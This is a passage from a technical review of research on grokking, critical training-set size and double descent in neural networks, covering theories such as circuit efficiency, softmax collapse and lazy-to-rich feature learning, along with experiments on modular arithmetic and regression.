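Experiments on addition modulo 127 and on the rearrangements of five objects, with ten runs per setting, followed the predicted trends. But Luo and colleagues fitted the curves to the measurements, so the agreement supports the form of the law more than its predictions of particular delays. The derivation assumes small learning rates and large batches. It doesn't explain the effect of training set size, which Power and colleagues stressed, because it gives no formula for that effect.

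The weight norm correlates with the timing of grokking, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still called the causal relationship unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested directly whether the norm controls the timing. They measured the norm at which a network normally generalised, then trained identical copies, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The copies generalised at every norm within the main range tested. Each increase of 10% of the normal value roughly doubled the time they needed, so in a shorter experiment some would have seemed never to generalise. Rescaling the weights only once made little difference, because training soon brought the norm back.

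These results are evidence that the norm of the weights affects grokking, but not that the network must reach a fixed norm. The effect also changed when Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network so that the size of the output depends less on the size of the weights.

### A late start to feature learning

Some networks grok while their weights grow, so shrinking weights cannot be the cause of grokking in those networks. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay. Its test accuracy rose late, and its weight norm increased throughout. Gromov's network grokked arithmetic modulo 97 when trained on 49% of the pairs, also without regularisation, and its weight norms began to rise just as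 it started to generalise.

Kumar and colleagues propose that the network starts in the kernel regime, where it fits the training set with its initial features, and learns useful features only later. In their main example, the target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A kernel model needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, whereas a network that adapts its features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, grokking is possible between about 100 and 10,000 examples. The network never generalises with fewer examples, and with more it generalises without a delay because its initial features are already good enough.

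This account predicts that anything that postpones feature learning will lengthen the delay, even if the initial weights stay the same. Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the training set, so the features barely change. Larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it, including in the transformer and task that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large initial weights also keep a network in the kernel regime, so the account applies to the experiments of Liu and colleagues too. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the two stages mathematically: a fast approach to the kernel solution, then a slow drift towards the one with learned features.

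Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking can also occur without feature learning, in linear regression with weight decay, where the features are fixed. Kumar and colleagues do not derive how long the delay should last or exactly how much data it requires, and they acknowledge that the role of adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which Power and colleagues used, is poorly understood.

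### When the softmax runs out of digits

Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss further by multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1. This moves the probability of each correct answer closer to 100% without changing any answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that training steps after this point largely scale up the scores in this way, which delays any useful change.

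Without weight decay, the scores keep growing until the computer's arithmetic fails. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits. When the correct answer's score leads the others by about 17, the exponentials of the other scores are less than a ten-millionth of the largest one and are lost to rounding when they are added to it. The calculated loss is then exactly zero, and the example no longer raises the correct answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

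"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance. With somewhat more data, the networks began to generalise but stopped improving at the onset of softmax collapse, when rounding errors set the loss on fitted examples to exactly zero and remove their gradient. They got further when the softmax used 64-bit numbers. Smaller training sets are easier to fit, so the collapse comes sooner, in some cases before any generalisation. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly let the network grok from 40% of the pairs without weight decay, even though its weight norm rose substantially.

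Prieto and colleagues' second change removed the delay by discarding, at each step, the part of the gradient that only changes the length of the current weight vector. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On this view, weight decay works because it opposes the same growth, but it does so only after the scores have become large.

The million-step division run generalised despite using a softmax and no weight decay. Prieto and colleagues suggest that "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that occur with the Adam optimiser, can prevent a complete collapse. The networks that Kumar and colleagues and Gromov studied minimised squared error, where larger outputs eventually overshoot the target. Prieto and colleagues' theory therefore explains why those networks needed no weight decay, but not why they were slow to generalise.

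### A side effect of poor settings?

Grokking may be mostly a result of poor training settings, since so many adjustments remove the delay. *Position* (2025) describes it as a special case of a badly initialised network. The encoding of the numbers also matters. The usual input has a separate position for each of the 113 numbers. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-bit code, training and test accuracy rose together, although the rule was still addition modulo 113.

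Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking has little practical importance. They point out that attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed, and that researchers who produced it on ordinary data usually had to make the initial weights unusually large. They see little value in explaining grokking for its own sake, but they consider it a useful extreme case for testing general theories of learning. They also credit it with prompting better measures of hidden progress and a more stable softmax.

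The objection is convincing about the length of the delay, but it is a weaker reason to ignore grokking on exact rules, where the delay appears with standard initial weights. While test accuracy is flat, an experimenter also cannot tell from the accuracy curves whether a network will ever generalise. Better settings do not remove the need for data either. Gromov found that momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, made grokking faster and possible with fewer examples, but a network trained on less than some fraction of the table failed to generalise even after long training.

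## The critical dataset size

Gromov suggested that the minimum share of the table a network needs to learn a rule could measure the rule's complexity. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that such a minimum exists because memorising is more efficient than computing the rule when the training set is small, but less efficient when it is large.

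### What one more example costs

A network needs larger weights to give the right answers higher scores, but weight decay penalizes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. If a network contains two circuits that both answer the training set correctly, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

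Suppose the training set grows by one example. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer, so the new example costs it nothing. A memorising circuit almost certainly gives a wrong answer and needs extra weight to correct it. In the simplest version of this argument, each stored example needs weights whose squares add up to m, and the rule needs weights whose squares add up to g. With D examples and a penalty of strength α, memorising costs αmD and the rule costs αg. The two costs are equal at

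D = g/m,

which is the critical dataset size. The penalty strength α cancels, so stronger or weaker weight decay should not move it. Real memorising circuits can share weights between examples, so their cost need not grow in exact proportion to D. The costs still cross as long as memorising starts out cheaper and its cost keeps growing past that of the rule.

Efficiency determines which circuit should dominate in the end, but generalization is delayed only if that circuit also develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training set. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the fully correct table needed half the norm of the other but started to grow more slowly, test loss fell late. When it needed twice the norm, test loss stayed high. When both tables grew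 equally fast, there was no delay. Varma and colleagues built these properties into the simulation, so it confirms only that they are enough to produce grokking.

### Tests on addition modulo 113

The main experiments used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs. Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers to measure the norm needed for memorising alone. They trained others on large sets to measure the norm needed for the rule alone, and checked that the waves of the angle-adding circuit produced more than 95% of the size of these networks' scores. For equally high scores, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the networks that computed the rule needed the same norm at every size. The norm needed varied considerably with the random start for both kinds of network, and the most efficient memorising networks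 needed a smaller norm than some of those that computed the rule. The critical size must therefore differ from run to run.

Varma and colleagues next trained networks on the full table until they had learned the rule, then continued training them on a small subset of it. The networks already answered every example in the subset correctly. But if the subset is smaller than the critical size, memorising it takes smaller weights than keeping the rule, so the theory predicts that the networks will lose the rule. On small subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. Final test accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Many of nine further tasks showed the same effect.

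Ungrokking, in which a network loses a rule it has learned after further training on a dataset below the critical size, is the strongest evidence for the theory. If small training sets only made the rule hard to find, a network that had already found it should keep it.

The critical size describes where training ends up when there is some weight decay, and it does not depend on how much. This is compatible with Power and colleagues' finding that weight decay reduced the number of examples a network needed, because they measured what a network learned within a fixed training budget. Weight decay can lower the number of examples needed within that budget by speeding up the switch, without changing the critical size.

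Near the critical size, the two circuits might also coexist, which would give middling test accuracy. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in this state, which they call semi-grokking, including one that finished at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at middling accuracy before learning the whole rule. A run with 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then rose to 100%. The weight norm dropped at the same time, so Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the circuit. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because it is consistent with the theory but not required by it.

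### Gaps in the theory

The theory relies on weight decay, but grokking also occurs without it, as in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this as the biggest limitation. They speculate that gradient descent has its own bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why reducing weight decay slows grokking but does not prevent it.

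The critical size also differs between the two ways of reaching middling accuracy. Ungrokking networks ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. The critical size therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the task and the type of network. On small training sets, networks that started from the learned rule also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the networks trained from scratch had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. In ordinary training, the data threshold can lie well above the size at which the rule becomes the more efficient solution.

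### When the data determine the representation

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed a different reason for a threshold in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. They suggested that a small training set does not determine how the network should represent the numbers. Their toy network gives each number an adjustable position, adds the positions of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. The main task was ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which gives 55 pairs because order does not matter.

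Suppose the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, fitting both examples requires the two sums of positions to be equal:

E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉.

With enough such equations, the ten numbers have to be evenly spaced along a line. A pair left out of training then maps to the same point as any trained pair with the same sum, so the decoder decodes it correctly.

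Counting equations gives a rough estimate of how much data this takes. There are ten unknown positions, but the starting point and the spacing can be anything, so at least eight equations are needed. If k training pairs have the same sum, they supply k − 1 equations. A random set of 16 pairs supplies about 5 equations on average, 22 pairs supply about 8, and 28 pairs about 13. The threshold should therefore be near 22 pairs, or 40% of the table. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues also got a threshold near 40% from a full calculation that allows for redundant equations. In their experiments, networks found the even spacing within 10,000 steps only when trained on more than about 40% of the table.

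Learning is slow just above the threshold because some departures from even spacing violate very few of these equations, so the training loss barely penalizes them. More data increases the penalty, and the network learns sooner.

A network with enough data may still fail to generalise. Trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, the toy network memorised them if its decoder learned quickly and its positions changed slowly. With suitable learning rates and weight decay, it generalised, sometimes after a delay.

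Both theories predict a threshold, but only circuit efficiency explains ungrokking. Evenly spaced numbers also satisfy every equation in a smaller training set, so the representation theory doesn't explain why removing examples would make the network stop using them. Varma and colleagues add that it doesn't explain semi-grokking either. The theory may still be right about the toy network, which can only add positions and so has few ways of computing the rule.

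### Three ranges of training set size

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses "critical data size" for something closer to the data threshold, namely the smallest training set with which a network reaches its final level of test accuracy. The network only memorises when the training set is well below this size, memorises first and generalises later when it is near this size, and does both together when it is well above.

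Their one-layer transformer showed this pattern when learning addition modulo 113. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50%. With about 2,000, it reached 100% after roughly 3,500 steps, although the network had memorised the training set within 500. With much more data, the network generalised after only about 500 steps. Such a threshold depends heavily on how long training runs. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 examples, and it learned the rule fully after about 18 million steps.

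Zhu and colleagues also trained small transformers to classify reviews as positive or negative, with initial weights ten times the usual size to induce grokking. On IMDB film reviews, test accuracy in one run jumped from 50% to 87% after about 350,000 steps. But as they increased the size of the training set, final accuracy rose gradually, from about 67% to 80%. On Yelp reviews, using a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points.

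Varma and colleagues' theory may explain why exact rules have sharper thresholds. It assumes that a network either memorises or computes the whole rule. A network classifying reviews, however, can learn that "awful" usually indicates a negative one without learning anything else.

### How the threshold grows with the modulus

With modulus M, the table has M² pairs. The threshold could be a fixed share of these pairs, or it could grow more slowly than M², so that the share falls as M grows.

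Huang and Li (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that any learner that treats the answer symbols interchangeably needs at least on the order of M examples. This includes gradient descent and Adam if the output layer starts with independent random weights. For example, with M/2 examples, at least half of the M possible answers never appear in training. The learner cannot tell those answers apart, so its accuracy on new questions is at most slightly above 50%.

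Kernel models need far more data. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove that models in the kernel regime need a constant share of all M² pairs as training examples. Training from a random start also treats the input symbols interchangeably, so a table with randomly renamed symbols is exactly as hard to learn as the original. A kernel chosen before training has to work for all the renamed tables at once, which is impossible with few examples for much the same reason as in Hsu's argument about parities. Below the required share, the model's average squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. But a model can have a large squared error and still give correct answers, and the paper leaves open whether the same limit holds for accuracy.

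Mohamadi and colleagues prove that once the features can change, about M^(5/3) examples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, for two-layer networks with squaring neurons that fit the training set with a large margin. The margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the runner-up, measured relative to the largest weight. They do not prove that training finds such a solution, but in experiments the largest weight did not grow with M, as the argument requires. They also tracked the kernel during training in two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer. It barely changed until the network had fitted the training set, and then it changed a great deal. This supports the explanation that grokking happens because feature learning starts late.

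*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) describes how two-layer networks learn features in three stages. In the first stage, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features. The error signal that reaches the hidden layer then starts to carry information about the answers, and in the second stage each neuron uses it to develop a feature independently. In the third stage, the neurons interact. Those with similar features push each other apart, and the error signal shifts to the features that are still missing.

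In the second stage, each neuron adjusts its weights w to increase

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖².

Here X holds the training inputs, σ(Xw) is the neuron's output on each of them, and Y holds the correct answers minus their average. E is large when the neuron's output varies strongly with the correct answer. If the training set is the whole addition table and the neurons square their inputs, every peak of E is a wave of a single frequency, as in the angle-adding circuit. Tian proves that a random training set of order M log M pairs is very likely to preserve these peaks. With too little data, the peaks can correspond to memorising instead, although Tian proves this only for the extreme case where all training examples have the same answer.

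On this view, ungrokking happens because removing examples changes the peaks. Near the boundary, both kinds of peak can exist, and the training settings determine which kind the network reaches. With M = 127 and 20% of the table used for training, a network trained with Adam learned the waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised the examples at 0.005.

The table gives each growth rate at M = 113, leaving out constants and, for the M^(5/3) result, logarithmic factors.

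| Result | Growth | At M = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Li, least possible for standard training | M | 113 |
| Tian, enough to preserve the wave features | M log M | 534 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, enough with a large margin | M^(5/3) | 2,641 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, necessary order for kernels | M² | 12,769 |

A simple count also leads to M log M. With n random pairs, the chance that a particular number never appears in first position is about e^(−n/M), so on average M × e^(−n/M) numbers are missing there. This average falls to one when n = M ln M, which is 534 for M = 113. With 800 pairs, the chance that at least one number is missing is below 10%. A network cannot learn from the data what to do with a number that never appears there. But one number missing from first position affects fewer than 1% of the questions, so incomplete coverage alone cannot explain why accuracy falls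 to chance.

The ungrokking experiments gave middling accuracy at 800 to 1,000 examples, fairly close to 534. This is only suggestive, because Tian's theorem leaves the constant in front of M log M unspecified, and M^(5/3) is just as close to the 2,000 examples a network needed when trained from scratch. For tables other than addition, Tian's bound also grows with the square of the dimension of the features. For rearrangements of five objects, most features have dimension four or more, so if the constant were 1, the bound would be at least 16 × 120 × ln 120, or about 9,200 pairs. However, Power and colleagues' networks learned this table from about 4,000.

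Varying the modulus is a better test, because doubling M from about 113 multiplies M log M by 2.3, M^(5/3) by 3.2 and M² by 4. Tian trained two-layer networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on addition with various moduli. The share of the table they needed fell as M grew, close to the predicted (log M)/M.

The number of examples needed also depends on the type of network. Huang and Li prove that networks with a fixed number of sine neurons need only about M examples, apart from logarithmic factors. A sine repeats at regular intervals, as remainders do, and two sine neurons are enough to represent the rule. In their experiments, transformers with sine neurons also needed less data than transformers with standard neurons.

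### Evidence for a constant share

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), however, in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained transformers on addition modulo many different primes and found a boundary at about the same share of the table for each. It was 39% in a broad sweep of 13 primes and 42% in a finer sweep of six primes from 149 to 397. If the number of pairs at the boundary grew as M log M, the share would have fallen by more than half between 149 and 397. At 397, the boundary is near 66,000 pairs, which is 28 times M ln M.

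A share of 39 to 42% cannot be a general limit, because other networks have learned modular addition from much less. For modulus 113, Varma and colleagues trained networks that learned it from 12% of the table, and Nanda and colleagues trained networks that learned it from 30%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* used 20% for modulus 97. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), networks grokked modular arithmetic with 30% of the data, but took longer than with 33%.

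The training budget may explain part of the disagreement. Bi and colleagues stopped every run after 40,000 steps with batches of 512. At the threshold size they found, this allowed about 2,200 passes through the training set for modulus 149, but only about 310 for modulus 397. The less thorough training on larger tables could have raised their thresholds enough to hide a fall in the share of the table needed.

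Bi and colleagues also kept the network the same size for every modulus, and they note that its capacity could become a bottleneck for much larger tables. They base their boundary on how much of the variation in the network's internal activity lies in its five strongest directions, rather than on test accuracy. This measure can change at a different training set size than accuracy does.

Mohamadi and colleagues' bound implies a constant share for kernel models. But the internal activity in Bi and colleagues' networks became more concentrated above the boundary, so those networks were probably not in the kernel regime. Tian's experiment is more relevant to the data threshold because Tian measured test accuracy directly, though in simpler networks.

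### More answers with the same inputs

In all these experiments, a larger modulus means both more possible answers and more possible inputs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, separated the two by always using the digits 0 to 9 as inputs and changing only the modulus. The network was a transformer with 11,856 weights, and the main task was ab + cd modulo M, which has 10,000 possible inputs.

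With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded for modulus 8, but only four of ten did for modulus 10. With 3,000 examples, all runs succeeded for both moduli. Changing the rule to (a + b)(c + d) made little difference. The threshold therefore seems to depend more on the number of answers than on how the rule combines its inputs.

On a smaller task, ab + c modulo M, the pattern was less regular. When networks were trained on 60% of the 1,000 possible inputs, every run succeeded for moduli from 5 to 8, half succeeded for 9 and three of ten for 10. But with 30%, all ten runs succeeded for modulus 6 and none for modulus 5. Ootani attributes this to 5 being a divisor of 10, which gives the digits additional structure. Changing the modulus also changes the rule, not just the number of possible answers. Moduli up to 10 are also too small to distinguish between growth rates such as M log M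 and M².

A network can fail to learn a rule that it is able to learn if the training set is too small. When Ootani trained a network on about 8% of the inputs for ab + cd modulo 10, none of ten runs succeeded. With 40%, the same network learned the task almost perfectly.

### Larger networks and larger tables

A larger training set also takes longer to memorise, so the delay can disappear as the table grows. Song and Ye measured the two times separately for modular division. For the time to generalise, they trained networks on half of the division table. For the time to memorise, they used random answers with the same information content. They fitted both to data from ten primes between 97 and 139:

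T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Both times are measured in passes through the training set. The modulus is p, and the number of weights is P. The fraction f is the number of bits needed to store the answers divided by the number of bits the network can hold.

For a network with 400,000 weights, the formulas give:

| Modulus | Training examples | Share of capacity needed | Passes to memorise | Passes to generalise |
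|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 4,656 | 10% | 13 | 61 |
| 113 | 6,328 | 14% | 25 | 57 |
| 139 | 9,591 | 22% | 86 | 52 |

Although the network has room to store the whole training set for all three moduli, it should memorise first only for the two smaller ones. For the largest, 139, it should find the rule first. A larger network would memorise sooner, so it could still grok at that modulus.

Song and Ye's boundary is larger than the critical dataset size. Below the critical size, a network memorises the training data and never switches to the rule. Grokking occurs between the two sizes. Above Song and Ye's boundary, the network learns the rule before it has finished memorising.

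Across the ten primes, the network size at which every run first showed the delay that marks grokking was almost perfectly correlated with the size at which the two times were predicted to cross. But it was typically about 32% smaller, so the formulas are better at ranking cases than at giving exact sizes. The error also changed with the training settings. Song and Ye caution that a network trained on the real table may memorise some of it while learning the rule, so the time to generalise may not be a clean measurement.

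The formulas also imply that no network size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168, or about 14,000 training examples. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at moduli 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

Network size can also affect how much data is necessary. Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with widths from 16 to 256 on film reviews and found that wider ones needed more data to reach the same accuracy. This might be partly because larger networks memorise faster. But they also multiplied the initial weights by ten, which favours memorising, so their result may not apply to networks with ordinary initial weights.

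## Double descent: when more data makes test error worse

Adding training examples can raise test error. The simplest model in which this happens is linear regression, where theorists can calculate the error exactly.

### One hundred unknown weights

Suppose each input has 100 features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features, and each training label is that answer plus noise of variance s. The model estimates the 100 weights from n examples. Each example gives one equation, so with fewer than 100 examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label, and the model uses the set with the smallest norm. With more than 100 examples, no set fits every label, and the model minimises the total squared error.

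Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the average test error for any number of features p. The label noise contributes

s × n/(p − n − 1) if n is at most p − 2, and

s × p/(n − p − 1) if n is at least p + 2.

For the three values of n in between, the average is infinite. Missing signal causes a separate error. When there are fewer examples than features, the model learns nothing about directions that no example covers, which adds (1 − n/p) times the squared length of the true weights to the test error. The table sets that squared length to 1 and excludes the noise in the test answers, which no model could predict.

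| Examples | Error from noise | Error from missing signal | Total if s = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.0s | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 4.2s | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 95 | 24s | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 105 | 25s | 0 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.0s | 0 | 0.04 |

With 95 training examples, the model's test error is no lower than with none. It needs about 112 examples to return to the error it had with 80.

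### Why an almost exactly determined fit amplifies noise

A model with two features is enough to show the cause. Let both true weights be 1. The first example has features 1 and 0 and the label 1, so the first weight must be 1. The second has features 1 and 0.1, so its correct label is 1.1, but noise has raised it to 1.2. The second weight times 0.1 must then equal the remaining 0.2, so the second weight is 2 instead of 1. An error of 0.1 in the label becomes an error of 1 in the weight because the two examples are nearly alike and only their small difference determines the second weight.

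With 95 examples and 100 features, almost every new example is of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyzes the effect of adding one example. The new example's squared length is about 100, but only about 5 of that lies in directions that the earlier examples don't span. To fit the new label and still fit the old ones, the model has to move its weights along this short component. If the component has length u and the model's prediction is off by r, the weights move by r/u.

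Write the error from noise after n examples as T(n) × s. Noise then makes r² equal to s × (1 + T(n)) on average, where the 1 comes from the new label and T(n) from the weights learned so far. For normally distributed features, 1/u² averages 1/(p − n − 2). This gives

T(n + 1) = T(n) + (1 + T(n))/(p − n − 2),

and starting from T(0) = 0, the solution is T(n) = n/(p − n − 1), the formula above. The 96th example alone raises T from 24 to 32. Well above 100 examples, many equations constrain each weight and their errors largely cancel.

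The shape of the curve depends on the noise. If s is 0, the error falls steadily to zero at 100 examples, with no peak. If s is 1 or more, meaning the noise is at least as strong as the signal, the error has no early descent, according to *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), and rises until the number of examples matches the number of features.

The curve can still have a peak when the labels are perfect. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also let the correct answer depend on features that the model does not receive. The squared weights of those features are added to s in the formulas, so in this model an unseen part of the rule has the same effect as noise.

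### Model size, training time and data

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, introduced the name double descent for a curve of test error against model size. They found that test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit its training set exactly, and then falls again. The U-shaped curve in textbooks includes only the first fall, while the model is too simple, and the rise once it overfits. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a model that weighted fixed random features had no predictive ability with 10,000 features, but with many more it beat the best of the small models. For a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, the number of training images multiplied by the ten outputs.

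They explain that a larger model has more exact fits to choose from, including some with a smaller norm. When they fitted ten points on a line, 40 random features gave a jagged curve with a scaled norm of 695, and 4,000 gave a smoother one with a norm of 159. Curves with this peak already appear in papers from around 1990, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that the peak is hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon.

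Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the idea to training time and data. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error on average. A bigger network or a longer run raises this number. They hypothesize that test error behaves oddly when this number is close to the training set size, whether the experimenter is changing the network size, the training time or the amount of data.

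The experiments on model size used image networks of varying width trained on CIFAR-10. In one of the main runs, 15% of the labels were wrong. Test error peaked at the width that was only just enough to fit the training set. Over training time, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all its labels, and fell again. For a medium-sized network that only just fitted them by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, the textbook U-shape. A small network kept improving.

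More data hurt some transformers trained to translate German into English. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences lowered test loss for most model sizes, but it also moved the peak in test loss towards larger models, because fitting more sentences takes a larger model. Some models were close to the size where the new peak occurred, and their test loss was higher with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000.

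Nakkiran and colleagues saw every version of double descent most strongly when some labels were wrong. Without wrong labels, the curve over model size only flattened near the threshold on CIFAR-10, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They found no peak over training time in any setting they tested without label noise. They doubt, though, that noise is the real cause. If an exact rule too complex for the network to learn altered some of the labels, the network would behave the same way even though the labels contained no randomness. The mismatch between the rule and the model would raise the test error, as with the features missing from the regression.

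### Removing the peak

Weight decay limits how much a model can fit noise. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in the regression above, more data never increases test error on average if the penalty on squared weights has the best strength. That strength is p × s divided by the squared length of the true weights, whatever the number of examples, and it equals 4 in the example with s = 0.04. With this penalty the error at 95 examples is about 0.21 instead of 1.00. The paper proves a similar result for model size, and well-tuned penalties also removed the peak in experiments with convolutional networks. The proof requires features that are independent and equally spread, and the paper constructs an unusual data distribution on which more data increases test error over some range even with the best penalty.

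Stopping training when test error is lowest also usually removes the peak. *Deep Double Descent* reports one exception when model size is varied and none when the amount of data is varied. Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces test error a lot near the threshold, as one would expect if each network amplifies noise differently.

Jeffares and van der Schaar say double descent matters little in practice, because ordinary regularisation suppresses it and studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. Some large models may also never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly could take about a billion weights, more than many networks trained on it at the time had. The number of weights may also be a misleading measure of a network's complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many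 effective parameters a network uses on new inputs, and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on those inputs, which removes much of the conflict with the textbook curve.

Theorists have rigorously characterised the peak for linear regression, random features and kernels, as reviewed in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). For deep networks with noisy labels, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes the mechanism as still not fully understood.

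### How data thresholds differ

The data threshold of an exact rule appears to have little in common with this peak. The labels contain no noise, and a regression without noise or missing features has no peak. Networks that learn modular addition also reach 100% training accuracy on both sides of the data threshold, whereas the regression's test error peaks where it can no longer fit its training set. And test accuracy stays at chance before it jumps, with no earlier fall in error. This last difference matters least, because a regression with strong noise has no early fall in error either.

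However, a peak in test loss may not show up in accuracy. A network that is guessing can hardly become less accurate, but it can become more confident in its wrong answers, which raises its loss. There are small signs of this even when all the labels are correct. On parities of four bits, the fixed kernel that Ganguli and Constantinescu tested had a slightly higher squared error than a model that always outputs zero.

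For the MLP on pointer value retrieval with three neighbours, the data threshold was nearly the same as the interpolation threshold, but accuracy rose from chance without falling first.

### Slow patterns that generalise

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that both phenomena come from patterns that a network learns at different speeds. In their model, the probability that a pattern gives the right answer on a training example at time t is

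γ/(1 + e^(−α(t − b))),

where γ is its final level, α its speed and b the time at which it is halfway there. One pattern is a quick heuristic that generalises well as far as it goes. The second is somewhat slower and only overfits. The third is slowest, generalises well and wins in the end. If the heuristic is useful, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, as in double descent. If the heuristic is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, the result is grokking. Davies and colleagues can turn one curve into the other by changing only the final levels of these two patterns.

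Their best evidence is a detail of the division run that Power and colleagues had not remarked on. Early in training, test accuracy rises slightly above chance and then drops. The network first learns that 0 divided by anything is 0, which covers about 1% of the table and so roughly doubles its accuracy. Memorising then pushes accuracy on the other entries below chance, probably because dividing a given nonzero number by different divisors never gives the same answer twice. An answer the network has memorised for one divisor is therefore wrong for all the others.

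They also predicted that grokking should appear as networks grow, and tested this by training transformers of different widths on division modulo 97. For suitable training times, test loss fell with width, rose sharply around the width at which the network could fit its training set, and then fell again.

The model describes these curves better than it explains them, because Davies and colleagues choose each pattern's speed and how well it generalises. The model therefore cannot predict how long a particular rule will take to learn or how much data it needs. Weight decay also complicates the analogy between double descent and grokking. In double descent it limits capacity and can keep a network from learning slow features, but in grokking it helps the network learn the slow solution sooner. Davies and colleagues suggest that it does so by hindering memorisation.

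### A map over model size and data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extend Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency to models of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that wider networks could memorise more random answers but needed fewer examples to learn the rule. The curves for memorising capacity and this critical dataset size cross when plotted against model size.

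Below the crossing, a growing network passes through three stages. A very small one cannot memorise all its examples, so it can lower its training loss further only by learning some of the rule. A somewhat larger one can memorise everything, and at that size memorising is also the more efficient solution, so its test accuracy collapses. In a still larger one, the rule is more efficient and accuracy recovers. Above the crossing, the middle stage disappears. Averages over 11 runs per setting followed this pattern:

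| Training examples | Final test accuracy as width grows from 4 to 100 |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rises, drops to zero for widths 24 to 40, partly recovers |
| 3,000 | Rises, with a dip at widths 28 to 36 |
| 4,000 or 5,000 | Rises throughout |

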